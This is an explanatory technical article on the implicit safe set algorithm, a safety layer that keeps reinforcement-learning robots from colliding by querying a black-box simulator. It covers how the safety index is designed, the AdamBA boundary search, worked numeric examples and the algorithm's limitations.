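# The implicit safe set algorithm: keeping reinforcement learning safe by querying a black-box simulator

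## The problem: safe actions without equations of motion

The implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA), developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is a method for keeping a robot from colliding with obstacles while it learns a task by trial and error. It works as a safety layer, which checks the actions the learning program proposes and replaces any that fail a test before they reach the robot. Many earlier safety layers rely on the robot's equations of motion, but ISSA needs only a simulator that returns the robot's next state for a given state and action.

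Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step a program, the agent, receives the current state, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. Over many steps it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to raise its expected total reward. To find a good policy, the agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and on a physical robot some of those actions end in a crash.

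A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a dangerous state, but the agent then learns to avoid crashes largely by crashing. More careful methods attach a cost to dangerous events and restrict that cost. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), separates methods that limit the expected total cost of a run from methods that impose a constraint at every step. A policy that crashes once in a hundred runs satisfies a limit of 0.01 expected crashes per run and can keep crashing at that rate forever, whereas a constraint at every step rules out even the first crash. In the survey's example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface.

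An expected-cost limit of zero would rule out every crash if it were met, because costs are never negative. But the algorithms that enforce such limits only approach them as training goes on. In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 paper that introduced ISSA, Zhao, He and Liu set the limit to zero for two standard algorithms of this kind and still recorded violations. ISSA is meant to prevent violations from the first step of training onward.

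### Safe now and already doomed

The safe set is the set of states that the user declares acceptable. For a mobile robot, it can be all positions at least a distance d_min from every obstacle. This definition doesn't account for speed, so it is a poor guide for choosing actions.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at 2 metres per second, has no room to turn, and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres short of the d_min line, its state is in the safe set, but even under full braking it crosses the line one second later, still moving at 1 metre per second. Looking one step ahead does not prevent this if the safety layer checks only distance. With a control period (the time between successive actions, written dt) of 0.1 seconds, a robot that starts 2.5 metres from the line can pass the check three times in a row at full speed,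 which leaves it 1.9 metres from the line and unable to stop in time.

The safety layer therefore has to confine the robot to a smaller set that excludes the doomed states. This set must be forward invariant, which means that a system that starts inside it never leaves. The full safe set in the example is not forward invariant, because some of its states lead out of it whatever the robot does. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call being in the safe set at one moment static safety, and being able to stay there dynamic safety. Another useful property is finite-time convergence, which means that a system that starts outside the smaller set enters it within a bounded number of steps.

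### The safe set algorithm

In 2014, Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka introduced the safe set algorithm, which does this for robots with known equations of motion, in *Control in a safe set*, a paper on robots that work alongside people. Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview* traces the later work of Liu's laboratory on safety controllers back to this algorithm. In *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (2018), Liu and Tomizuka make the algorithm part of a larger system. A slow planner works out an efficient path, and a fast safety controller corrects the resulting actions when they become dangerous. ISSA keeps the safety controller but replaces the planner with a learning agent. The action the agent proposes, before any correction, is called the nominal action.

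The algorithm's main device is the safety index, written φ, a number computed from the state that is positive when the robot has to act. For an obstacle at distance d, ISSA uses

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ

where ḋ is the rate of change of d, and σ, n and k are positive numbers that the designer chooses. With several obstacles, φ is the largest of their separate values. When the robot approaches an obstacle ḋ is negative, so the last term raises φ, and raises it more the faster the approach.

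In the wall example, with n = 1, k = 2 seconds and the small margin σ neglected, a robot approaching at 2 metres per second has φ equal to 4 minus the number of metres left before the d_min line. The robot that is 1.5 metres from the line and cannot stop in time has φ = 2.5. φ reaches zero 4 metres from the line, where the robot still has ample room to stop. The minimum k depends on the robot's top speed and its brakes.

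A low φ does not guarantee that a state is safe. A robot half a metre inside the forbidden zone is too close to the wall, but if it is retreating at 1 metre per second, it has φ = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The set to make forward invariant therefore consists of the states in the safe set that also have φ ≤ 0.

Including ḋ also makes the rate of change of the index φ respond directly to the robot's actions. An action such as braking cannot instantly change the robot's distance or speed, but it does instantly change its acceleration, and therefore how fast ḋ changes. Liu and Tomizuka formally require this of φ. They also require that φ vary smoothly in time, and that a robot starting in the safe set can never leave it as long as its actions make φ fall whenever φ is zero or more.

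With known dynamics, finding such actions is easy. Suppose the equations of motion have the form

ẋ = p(x) + q(x)·u

where x is the state and u the action. The functions p and q may be complicated, but the action enters linearly. Control engineers call such systems control-affine. By the chain rule, the rate of change of the index is

φ̇ = ∇φ·p(x) + ∇φ·q(x)·u

The safe set algorithm demands that φ fall at some minimum rate c whenever φ is zero or more, so that φ̇ ≤ −c. Moving the terms without u to the right-hand side gives

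L·u ≤ r, with L = ∇φ·q(x) and r = −c − ∇φ·p(x)

At any moment, L is a known vector and r is a known number. (If the obstacle is a moving person, r includes another term for the person's predicted movement.) The inequality therefore divides the space of actions along a flat boundary, and the safe actions are the half-space on one side of it.

In the wall example, the action is a single number, the forward acceleration a, so the half-space is a half-line. At 2 metres per second, φ̇ = 2 + 2a. If we require only that φ not rise (c = 0), a must be at most −1, which is full braking. If the agent proposes to speed up at 0.5 metres per second squared, the nearest safe action is −1.

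For robots with several controls, the task is to find the action u closest to the nominal action u_r:

minimise ‖u − u_r‖² subject to L·u ≤ r and the limits of the motors

If the motor limits are also linear, this is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which standard solvers can solve fast enough to run at every control step. The safety constraint limits actions to a half-space, which is convex and therefore much easier to optimise over than the region of positions outside an obstacle. That region is not convex, since a straight line between two safe positions can pass through the obstacle.

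As Wei and Liu explain in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (2019), if motor limits are ignored, the correction changes only the part of the nominal action that lies along L, the direction that affects φ. They also compare the safe set algorithm with related methods, the best known of which is control barrier functions. These lead to a similar quadratic program but bound φ̇ by a multiple of φ, so they may correct an action while φ is still negative. Wei and Liu found that the safe set algorithm intervenes later, less often and more abruptly than barrier functions do.

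In 2014, Liu and Tomizuka proved that a safe action always exists if actions are unbounded, but real motors have limits. If the robot in the example could brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared, the safe actions would still be those with a ≤ −1, but the robot could not perform any of them.

### What a simulator cannot supply

Everything above requires written equations for p and q. In reinforcement learning, the designer often has no such equations, or has equations in which the action does not enter linearly. The designer may well have a black-box simulator, a function f(x, u) that takes a state x and an action u and returns the next state. A program can evaluate this function but not inspect it. The simulator could be a digital twin (a detailed simulation of a particular machine) or a neural network trained on recorded movements. Evaluating it once for one candidate action is called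 a query.

The safety test carries over to this setting with little change. The safe action set at state x contains the actions u for which

φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}

where η is the decrease in φ demanded at each step while φ is positive. If φ is zero or less, the next state must also have φ at or below zero. If φ is above η, it must fall by at least η. If it is positive but smaller than η, getting down to zero is enough. Checking one action against this test takes one query.

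With a black-box simulator, the safe actions can no longer be assumed to form a half-space. There is no L and r to give a solver, and a query shows whether one action is safe but not whether its neighbours are. If the action did enter linearly, a few queries would be enough to estimate L and r, and the quadratic program could be solved much as before. Dalal and colleagues took a related approach in 2018, learning a linear model from recorded data and using a formula to calculate the correction from it. Zhao and colleagues object in their 2025 paper that most systems do not fit the linear assumption, and that in discrete time some states may have no safe action, which a half-space cannot represent.

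An engineer with the equations can also calculate the lowest φ̇ that the motors can produce, and so confirm that a safe action exists. With a black box, the engineer can only test individual actions, and a thousand failed queries don't rule out a safe action among those not tried.

ISSA has one part for each difficulty. Before the robot moves, the designer chooses the index parameters σ, n and k by a rule that uses only bounds on speed, acceleration and turning. Under stated assumptions, this rule ensures that some safe action exists in every state. While the robot moves, the safety layer queries the simulator to check the nominal action. The robot carries out the action if it passes; otherwise, the layer searches for a safe action close to it, using a method built around a line search named AdamBA (adaptive momentum boundary approximation). The layer needs no information about how the agent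 chose the nominal action, so in principle it can be used with any learning algorithm. The rule for choosing the index parameters applies only to collision avoidance for mobile robots on a flat plane, with robot and obstacles treated as circles.

Zhao and colleagues call this method "model-free", which can mislead. In reinforcement learning, the term usually describes an agent that learns from the transitions it experiences and cannot predict the outcome of an action it has not taken. ISSA relies on such predictions for many candidate actions at a time. It doesn't need equations of motion, but it does need a model that it can query from the robot's present state, and the 2023 survey accordingly lists black-box dynamics among ISSA's assumptions. The 2025 paper states that it does not analyse guarantees on the simulator's accuracy, so its proofs apply only to a robot that moves as f predicts.

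### Three versions, 2021 to 2025

The algorithm has appeared in three versions with different guarantees. Zhao and colleagues presented the first at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2021. It contained the rule for the index, the AdamBA search and a proof of forward invariance. The proof assumed a control period so short that the robot behaves almost as if it were under continuous control. The rule set η to zero, so φ did not have to fall when it was positive, and a robot that started in an unsafe state was not guaranteed to reach a safe one.

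Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) removed both restrictions in a longer preprint that May, *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They took the control period into account and gave a corresponding second rule for the index. They also added a convergence trigger, CTrigger, which stops the robot from circling an obstacle without ever becoming safe. With this trigger, they proved finite-time convergence as well as forward invariance.

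The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in December 2025, under the same title. Its theorems are substantially the same as the preprint's, but some conditions are more exact. The 2024 preprint required only that the safe set not be a collection of isolated points. The journal version requires a regular set, one that equals its interior together with that interior's boundary, and the set must contain forward-invariant subsets. The preprint also assumed that each permitted combination of acceleration and turning rate is produced by some action. The journal version instead assumes that the robot's low-level controller can reach any such combination within one control period, a more concrete condition that an engineer could check on a given robot. The main experimental result is the same in all three versions. The algorithm had no safety violations in Safety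 Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and earned modestly less reward.

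## Choosing the safety index from speed and braking limits

ISSA can replace a dangerous action with a safe one only if a safe one exists. When braking is limited, whether one exists depends on how the designer sets σ, n and k. *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2022) treats this as a design problem of choosing the parameters so that, in every state where φ is zero, some action within the motor limits keeps φ from rising. Zhao and colleagues solved the problem for mobile robots in 2021 with a single inequality.

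### What each term does

For one obstacle, the index is

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ

The term d_min^n − d^n is positive when the distance d is below the permitted minimum d_min and negative when it is above, whatever the value of n. Changing n therefore does not change the safe set, only how φ varies with distance. If d_min is 0.15 metres and σ and k stay the same, φ is higher with n = 2 than with n = 1 at distances between 0.15 and 0.85 metres, and lower beyond that. In the 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues similarly describe the general effect of a larger n as strict when close and permissive when far.

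The parameter k weights the speed of approach and, when n = 1, is a time in seconds. In that case, if σ is ignored, φ is zero when the remaining distance to the d_min line equals k times the approach speed, so the robot must stay at least k seconds of travel away from the line. A robot that moves inward while holding φ at zero slows down in proportion to the distance left, so it keeps getting closer to the line without crossing it.

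The margin σ is needed because a retreating robot can have a negative φ even inside the forbidden zone. To enter the zone, a robot has to cross its boundary, where d = d_min and the distance terms cancel. There, φ ≤ 0 means that ḋ ≥ σ/k. Since σ is positive, a robot at the boundary with φ ≤ 0 is already moving away, so it cannot enter.

### The assumptions

The rule for choosing the parameters rests on four assumptions:

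- The relative speed v between robot and obstacle never exceeds v_max. The relative acceleration a lies between a_min and a_max, and the turn rate w between w_min and w_max. Both ranges include zero, and a_min is negative, so it stands for the hardest braking.
- For every combination of a and w within those ranges, some action produces it.
- The control period is vanishingly short.
- At most one obstacle at a time is critical, meaning that its own value of φ is zero or more.

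The turn rate here is the rate of change of α, the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the obstacle, so it also includes the obstacle's apparent motion as the robot drives past.

### Deriving the rule

A robot moving at speed v, at angle α to the obstacle, changes its distance at the rate

ḋ = −v·cos α

Differentiating once more gives

d̈ = −a·cos α + v·w·sin α

The designer sets η to zero in this version of the rule. If φ is negative, every action passes the safety test, because φ cannot climb to zero within a vanishingly short step. If φ is zero or more, an action passes when φ̇ ≤ 0. The derivative of the index is

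φ̇ = −n·d^(n−1)·ḋ − k·d̈

Substituting the expressions for ḋ and d̈ turns φ̇ ≤ 0 into

−a·cos α + v·w·sin α ≥ n·d^(n−1)·v·cos α / k

Most states satisfy this easily. If v is zero, choosing a = 0 makes both sides zero. If the robot is moving away or exactly sideways, cos α is zero or negative, and a = w = 0 is enough. That leaves the robot that is getting closer. Dividing by v·cos α, which is now positive, gives

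−a/v + w·tan α ≥ n·d^(n−1) / k

The robot does best by braking as hard as it can (a = a_min) and turning away from the obstacle. Turning away makes w·tan α positive, or zero if the obstacle is straight ahead.

It remains to find the state in which even this action does worst. Three quantities can vary: the distance, the angle and the speed. For n ≥ 1 the right-hand side is largest when d is large, but the robot has to act only where φ ≥ 0, and that limits d:

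d^n ≤ σ + d_min^n + k·v·cos α

Putting the largest permitted d into the right-hand side gives

n(σ + d_min^n + k·v·cos α)^((n−1)/n) / k

This is greatest when the robot heads straight for the obstacle, with cos α = 1, and at that angle turning contributes nothing. It also grows with speed for n > 1, while the braking term −a_min/v shrinks. The worst case is therefore a head-on approach at full speed, and a safe action exists there if

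n(σ + d_min^n + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min/v_max

This is the design rule. The robot's turning limits do not appear in it, because steering does not help in the worst case. Within the model the rule is also exact: a k that violates it leaves the head-on approach at full speed without any safe action. (In one intermediate line of the proof, Zhao and colleagues print k·v·cos α with the wrong sign, but the later lines and the rule itself have it right.)

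Other obstacles are then easy to include, because only one of them is critical. The rest have negative values of φ, which cannot reach zero in a vanishingly short step, so any action that is safe for the critical obstacle is safe for all of them. This and the argument about σ together give forward invariance, provided that the safety layer finds the safe action.

For a stationary obstacle, the proof only requires that the robot can brake at a_min in a straight line from any speed, which is weaker than the assumption about a and w. As the robot drives straight past the obstacle, the obstacle shifts toward the robot's side, so w·tan α is positive without any steering.

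### An example robot

With n = 1, the exponent (n−1)/n is zero and the bracket becomes 1, so σ and d_min drop out. The rule is then

k ≥ v_max / |a_min|

The right-hand side is the time the robot needs to brake from top speed to a standstill. In the earlier example of the robot driving at a wall, this time is 2 seconds, which is the value used for k.

For a smaller robot with v_max = 1 m/s, a_min = −5 m/s², d_min = 0.15 m, σ = 0.01 and n = 1, k must be at least 0.2 seconds. With k = 0.2, a robot approaching head-on at full speed reaches φ = 0 at a distance of 0.36 metres. It needs only 0.1 metres to stop, so it could wait until 0.25 metres to brake. Such a simple index makes the robot brake earlier than it has to, because holding φ at zero takes full braking only at top speed and gentler braking as the robot slows, which uses more distance.

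If the designer chooses k = 0.1 instead, the robot reaches φ = 0 at 0.26 metres. Even under full braking, φ̇ is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so φ rises and no action passes the test. However, a robot that braked fully would still stop at 0.16 metres, just outside the forbidden zone. With k = 0.05, the robot reaches φ = 0 at 0.21 metres, and full braking stops it at 0.11 metres, inside the zone. So if k is only slightly below the limit, the guarantee fails even though the robot can still avoid a collision.

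With n = 2, the rule becomes

2·√(0.01 + 0.0225 + k) / k ≤ 5

Squaring and rearranging gives 25k² − 4k − 0.13 ≥ 0, so k must be at least about 0.188. This is lower than the 0.2 needed with n = 1, whereas Zhao and colleagues remark that raising n "typically necessitates raising" k. Larger exponents do follow the remark:

| n | Smallest permitted k | Distance at which φ reaches zero, head-on at 1 m/s |
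|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 s | 0.36 m |
| 2 | 0.188 m·s | 0.47 m |
| 3 | 0.241 m²·s | 0.63 m |
| 4 | 0.440 m³·s | 0.82 m |

But the values of k have different units, so they can't be compared directly. In centimetres instead of metres, the first two are 0.2 and 18.8, so k rises with n instead of falling. The distances in the last column can be compared, and they grow with n. If σ and d_min are small, the distance at the smallest permitted k is about n·v_max²/|a_min|, which is 2n times the braking distance. For this robot, a larger exponent only makes the safety layer intervene sooner. The later rule for a real control period fixes n at 1.

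### How k affects safe actions and reward

In the 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues illustrated the effect of the index with heat maps from Safety Gym. They picked one unsafe state at random and simulated how φ would change for each combination of driving and turning commands, colouring the combination red if φ would rise and blue if it would fall.

With a plain distance index, σ + d_min − d, the whole map was red, so no action was safe in this state. If the robot is approaching an obstacle, it gets closer over the next short step under every command, even full braking.

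For the full index with n = 2, the researchers drew four maps, with k at 0.25, 0.75, 2 and 5. The blue area grew with k. The maps cover only one state of one robot, so they don't prove that safe actions exist elsewhere, but the derivation predicts the same pattern for any approaching robot. The condition φ̇ ≤ 0 requires d̈ to be at least n·d^(n−1)·v·cos α / k. This threshold falls as k rises but never reaches zero, so the robot still has to reduce its speed of approach however large k is.

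A larger k also has a drawback. When the researchers trained agents with different values of k to drive a robot to a series of goals among four circular hazards, the average reward fell as k rose. A larger k leaves more safe actions in each state where the safety layer restricts the robot, but it also makes φ positive in many more states, so the layer restricts the robot much more of the time. With n = 1, the example robot at full speed reaches φ = 0 at 0.36 metres if k is 0.2 seconds, and at 1.16 metres if k is 1 second.

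Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best k is the smallest one that leaves a safe action in every state, which is the value that makes the rule an equality. This k is best for reward if v_max and a_min are known exactly, but it leaves no room for error in either. If k = 0.2 but the example robot can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, then φ̇ is at least 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 in a head-on approach at full speed, and the safe action set is empty. A designer who is unsure of the brakes has to choose a larger k and accept less reward.

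### Two critical obstacles

The assumption of a single critical obstacle concerns the robot's surroundings, so no choice of parameters can make it true. Suppose the example robot, with n = 1 and k = 0.2, stands still in a narrow aisle, where it can only drive forward or back. Two carts approach it from opposite ends, each at a steady 0.5 metres per second. When both are 0.26 metres away, both values of φ are zero. If the robot accelerates forward at a, they change at the rates

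- front cart: 0.5 + 0.2a
- rear cart: 0.5 − 0.2a

The front value rises unless a is at most −2.5, and the rear value rises unless a is at least 2.5. The robot can meet either condition, but not both. Since φ is the larger of the two values, it rises whatever the robot does, so the safe action set is empty.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives a general test for such conflicts when each constraint is linear in the action. The test adds the constraints together after multiplying each by a positive weight, with the weights chosen so that the action cancels out. No action satisfies all the constraints exactly when some such choice of weights leaves a false statement. Here, adding the two conditions cancels a and leaves 1 ≤ 0. Stronger motors would not help, because the conflict does not depend on the motor limits. A designer who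 has only a black-box simulator cannot apply the test, because it requires formulas for the constraints.

Stationary obstacles are easier to handle. If two of them are ahead of the robot and both are critical, braking in a straight line keeps both values from rising. A designer can also space fixed obstacles so that no two are critical at once. For the example robot, an obstacle is critical only within 0.36 metres, so it is enough to keep their centres more than 0.72 metres apart. A designer cannot guarantee such spacing for people or other vehicles that move freely.

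The problem is much worse for robots with many moving parts. Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, model a humanoid as 19 collision volumes, often with more than ten obstacles nearby. The controller has to handle more than 200 constraints, including those that prevent collisions between the robot's own limbs. Some conflicts between constraints are physical, as when something moves towards a robot that is already hemmed in. Others come from the method, as when a wrist between two flat surfaces may be closer than d_min to both. If each constraint requires the wrist to move away at some minimum speed, it cannot satisfy both, even though it could safely stay where it is.

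The researchers know of no method that could choose compatible indices for a problem of this size. Their algorithm relaxes conflicting constraints as little as possible, so the robot has an action available in every state, but safety is no longer guaranteed. Zhao and colleagues list obstacle avoidance in dense clutter among the problems that ISSA leaves open.

### What the designer still has to know

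To apply the rule, the designer needs reliable limits on speed and braking, both relative to the obstacle. The robot's mass, its wheel friction and how motor commands turn into motion can all stay inside the simulator. If the example robot shares a floor with carts that move at up to 0.5 metres per second, v_max is 1.5 metres per second and k must be at least 0.3 seconds. If a cart can also accelerate towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second squared, the relative braking limit falls from 5 to 4.5 metres per second squared, and the minimum k rises to 0.33 seconds. The safety layer also needs the distance to each obstacle and how fast that distance is changing, since φ depends on both.

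The designer can measure the braking limit without equations. In the 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues obtained a_min and a_max by applying extreme commands in the simulator and recording the accelerations. They report that their wheeled robot can accelerate at up to 2.5 metres per second squared and turn at up to 4 radians per second, and that its low-level controller reaches any requested combination within 6 milliseconds. The rule requires a deceleration that the robot can achieve in every state, which is its weakest full braking on any floor and at any speed. Using the strongest braking recorded would make k too small.

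Zhao and colleagues call their assumptions easy to meet in practice, but many robots do not have the same acceleration available at every speed. *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (Chen, Zhao and Liu, 2023) gives the example of a four-legged robot, which can accelerate forward from rest but not at top speed. This does not matter if the robot only ever has to brake, but at top speed it cannot accelerate away from a faster obstacle coming up from behind.

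Two of the three had worked on ISSA, yet they describe its design rule as "hard to generalize" beyond simplified wheeled robots. In their alternative, the action limits may vary with the state, and a numerical solver looks for index parameters together with a proof that a safe action exists wherever φ ≥ 0. This covers more kinds of robot, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of controls and the number of state constraints. It also requires explicit equations of motion, which ISSA was designed to do without.

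## Searching the simulator for a safe action

The design rule for the safety index ensures that a safe action exists, but the safety layer still has to find it, using nothing but queries. The layer first queries the nominal action u_r. If that action fails the test, the layer looks for the safe action that departs from it least:

minimise ‖u − u_r‖² subject to φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0} and the limits of the motors

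The objective is the same as in the original safe set algorithm's quadratic program, but the constraint now depends on the simulator's output, so the layer can check only one action at a time.

The layer has no access to the reward, so it uses closeness to the nominal action as a proxy. It may therefore choose hard braking when a sharp turn, farther from the nominal action, would have taken the robot past the obstacle. Closeness also depends on units. A difference of 1 in acceleration counts the same as a difference of 1 in turn rate, even though the two measure different things. For the wheeled robot in Safety Gym, both commands run from −10 to 10, so they are at least on the same scale. On other robots, the designer should rescale the controls first.

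### Why the best answer lies on the edge

When the nominal action is unsafe, the nearest safe action always lies on the edge of the safe action set, right beside unsafe actions. Zhao and colleagues call this a key insight and derive it from the convexity of the objective. If the nearest safe action had only safe actions around it, moving it slightly towards the nominal action would give a closer safe action, so the original action would not be the nearest.

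This argument still holds when the motors have limits. Each control has a lower and an upper limit, so if the robot can perform two actions, it can also perform every action on the straight line between them. The safe action set can have any shape, including several separate pieces.

The layer can therefore search only the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. On a ray (a straight line that starts at the nominal action and runs in one direction), the best action is the first safe one. This replaces a search over several controls at once with many searches along single lines.

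### How AdamBA searches along a ray

AdamBA needs a starting action, a number of directions m, a first step β and a tolerance ε. In ISSA's first phase it starts from the nominal action and works as follows:

1. It draws m random directions from a Gaussian distribution and scales each to length 1.
2. Along each direction, it moves a distance β from the nominal action and queries the result. If the action is unsafe, it doubles the step and moves on from there, so the trials lie at distances β, 3β, 7β, 15β and so on. It stops when a trial is safe or falls outside the range of the motors. If a trial falls outside the range, AdamBA drops the direction.
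3. If a trial is safe, an edge must lie between it and the unsafe trial before it. AdamBA queries the midpoint and moves one end of the bracket there, so that one end stays safe and the other unsafe. It repeats this until the ends are less than ε apart, and keeps the safe end.

ISSA then compares the safe ends from all the directions and returns the one closest to the nominal action.

Zhao and colleagues call the search directions "gradient vectors", but the directions are random, and a black-box simulator supplies no gradients. Their term "momentum" refers only to doubling the step. They trace the idea to the adaptive line search that Larry Armijo published in 1966. Unlike an ordinary line search, which looks for a lower value of a function, AdamBA looks for a change of label.

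### A worked search

The example robot from the last section, with n = 1, k = 0.2 seconds and η = 0, is heading straight for an obstacle at 0.4 metres per second. When it is 0.24 metres away, φ is zero. With a very short control period, φ changes at the rate 0.4 + 0.2a, so accelerations from −5 (the braking limit) to −2 are safe. The layer does not have this formula, so it has to find a safe acceleration by querying the simulator.

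Suppose the agent proposes to speed up at +3, and the motors allow anything from −5 to 5. With a single control there are only two directions, up and down. Going up with a first step of 0.5, AdamBA tries 3.5 and 4.5, both unsafe. The next trial would be 6.5, which is outside the range, so it drops this direction. Going down, with a tolerance of 0.05, it makes the following queries:

| Stage | Acceleration tested | Result | Width of the bracket |
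|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 2.5 | unsafe | |
| Doubling | 1.5 | unsafe | |
| Doubling | −0.5 | unsafe | |
| Doubling | −4.5 | safe | 4 |
| Bisection | −2.5 | safe | 2 |
| Bisection | −1.5 | unsafe | 1 |
| Bisection | −2 | safe | 0.5 |
| Bisection | −1.75 | unsafe | 0.25 |
| Bisection | −1.875 | unsafe | 0.125 |
| Bisection | −1.9375 | unsafe | 0.0625 |
| Bisection | −1.96875 | unsafe | 0.03125 |

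After seven bisections the bracket is narrower than 0.05, and AdamBA returns −2. This is the exact edge only because −2 is one of the midpoints. If the edge were at −2.01, the same search would return −2.03125.

AdamBA uses only the label of each trial, although every query also yields the value of φ. In this example, φ would rise at 0.3 metres per second with an acceleration of −0.5 and fall at 0.5 metres per second with −4.5. A straight line through these two values crosses zero at −2, so interpolation would have found the edge in one query instead of seven. Interpolation works this well only because φ̇ is linear in the acceleration here. Bisection halves the bracket at every query whatever the simulator contains, so it suits a black box the designer knows nothing about.

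### When the first phase finds nothing

Now suppose that the floor is wet. Any command below −3 locks the wheels, and the robot slides on, slowing by less than 2 metres per second squared. Only commands from −3 to −2 are then safe. (On such a floor k = 0.2 would be too small for a robot at top speed, but at 0.4 metres per second a safe action still exists.)

The downward trials are again 2.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −4.5. This time all four fail, because the step from −0.5 to −4.5 skips over the safe commands. The next trial, −12.5, is outside the range. The upward direction fails as before, so the first phase returns nothing.

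With more than one control, the random directions can also all miss the safe actions. Suppose the robot can turn as well as brake, both controls run from −5 to 5, and every action with an acceleration of −2 or less is safe. From a nominal acceleration of +3 with no turning and a first step of 0.5, AdamBA succeeds only along rays within about 42 degrees of pure braking. Other rays leave the allowed range before reaching a safe action. A random direction falls within that angle 23 percent of the time, so if a search tries ten directions, all of them miss about 7 percent of the time.

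In either case, ISSA starts its second phase. It queries a coarse grid of actions covering the whole range, then progressively finer grids, until one action passes. This action is called the anchor. On the wet floor, a first grid of −5, 0 and 5 fails. Halving the spacing adds −2.5, which passes.

The anchor is safe but may be needlessly far from the nominal action, so ISSA searches the line between the two. It runs AdamBA again from the nominal action, only toward the anchor, with a first step of a quarter of the distance. The distance from +3 to −2.5 is 5.5, so the first step is 1.375. AdamBA tries 1.625 and −1.125, which are both unsafe. The next trial, −6.625, is outside the range, so this search fails too.

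ISSA then searches from the anchor towards the nominal action until the label changes from safe to unsafe. The first trial is −1.125 again, because three quarters of the way from one end is one quarter of the way from the other. ISSA has already found this action unsafe, so the search cannot fail. Five bisections between −2.5 and −1.125 narrow the bracket to a width of 0.043, and AdamBA returns the bracket's safe end, about −2.027.

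This arrangement lets Zhao and colleagues prove that the second phase always returns an action once it has an anchor, but a simpler procedure would give the same guarantee. Because the nominal action is unsafe and the anchor is safe, a program could immediately bisect between them. In the example, seven bisections give the same −2.027. Direct bisection also stays between the two actions. In the printed procedure, the third trial from the nominal end lies well beyond the anchor, and if it lands in a separate piece of the safe action set, the search can return an action farther from the nominal one than the anchor was.

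The result also depends on which grid point serves as the anchor. In the example with turning, the nearest safe action is to brake at −2 without turning, a distance of 5 from the nominal action. The search finds this action if the anchor has an acceleration of −5 and no turning. If the first safe grid point is the corner where both controls are at −5, the line from the nominal action first reaches a safe action at an acceleration of −2 and a turn rate of about −3.1, a distance of 5.9. The printed algorithm uses the first anchor it finds. Testing the rest of the grid and using the nearest safe point would take more queries but often give a smaller correction.

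Zhao and colleagues call the result of the second phase a local optimum in one lemma of the 2025 paper. This is correct for a single control, to within the tolerance, but usually wrong for several, because a small move along the edge can bring the action closer to the nominal one, as it would at the turn rate of −3.1. They use the more accurate word "sub-optimal" in the proposition that rests on the lemma.

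### What the tolerance affects

ISSA returns only actions that have passed the safety check in the simulator. AdamBA brackets the edge of the safe set between a safe action and an unsafe one, then returns the safe action it has already queried rather than an estimate of the edge. The tolerance therefore doesn't affect whether the returned action is safe, only how much farther it is from the nominal action than it needed to be along that ray.

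In the first worked search, a tolerance of 5 would make AdamBA stop as soon as it had a bracket and return −4.5. This is safe, but the robot would brake more than twice as hard as necessary. With a tolerance of 3, AdamBA would return −2.5 after one bisection. A layer that runs out of time can also stop the bisection at any point and use the safe end of its current bracket.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the returned action lies within ε of an edge on the ray that AdamBA searched. The nearest safe action may lie in a direction that AdamBA never tried, and a smaller ε cannot make up for a poor set of directions. The 2021 version accordingly says that the error bound depends on how finely the directions cover the range.

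The 2025 paper recommends choosing a tolerance to suit the resolution of the motors, since the robot can't carry out a finer command. The program should round each candidate to a command the motor accepts before it queries the simulator, because rounding afterward can make a safe action unsafe. Suppose the edge is at −2.01, AdamBA returns −2.03125 and the motor accepts commands only in steps of 0.1. The motor would carry out −2.0, an unsafe command that AdamBA has already rejected.

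A returned action also has little margin, because it lies at or near the edge by design. A small error in the simulator can make it unsafe on the real robot, whereas the −4.5 that a very loose tolerance would give could stay safe despite a much larger error.

### Choosing the first step

Zhao and colleagues recommend a first step of 5 to 10 percent of the "state-space scale" and a growth factor of 2. Since the steps are differences between actions, the relevant scale must be the width of the action range. The example robot's range is 10 wide, so its first step would be between 0.5 and 1. For commands between −10 and 10, the first step would be between 1 and 2.

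They warn that too small a first step wastes queries on doubling, while too large a step overshoots and lengthens the bisection. Both effects are mild, because halving or doubling the first step usually changes the number of queries on a ray by about one. The size of the first step matters more for whether the ray finds anything.

On the dry floor, where everything from −5 to −2 is safe, a first step of 0.5 succeeds. A first step of 0.6 also follows the advice, but its trials are 2.4, 1.2, −1.2 and −6. Because −6 is outside the range, AdamBA drops the direction, even though 30 percent of the range is safe. Any first step between about 0.54 and 0.71 fails in the same way. The second phase would still find a safe action, but only after a grid search.

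A small change would prevent this failure. When a step would leave the range, the program could test the last action on the ray that the motors allow before stopping. In the example this is −5, full braking, which is safe. The limits of the range are worth testing in any case, because if the designer has chosen the smallest permitted k, full braking is the only safe action in a head-on approach at top speed. A search that tests only actions short of the limit will miss it, and so will a grid that leaves out the end points.

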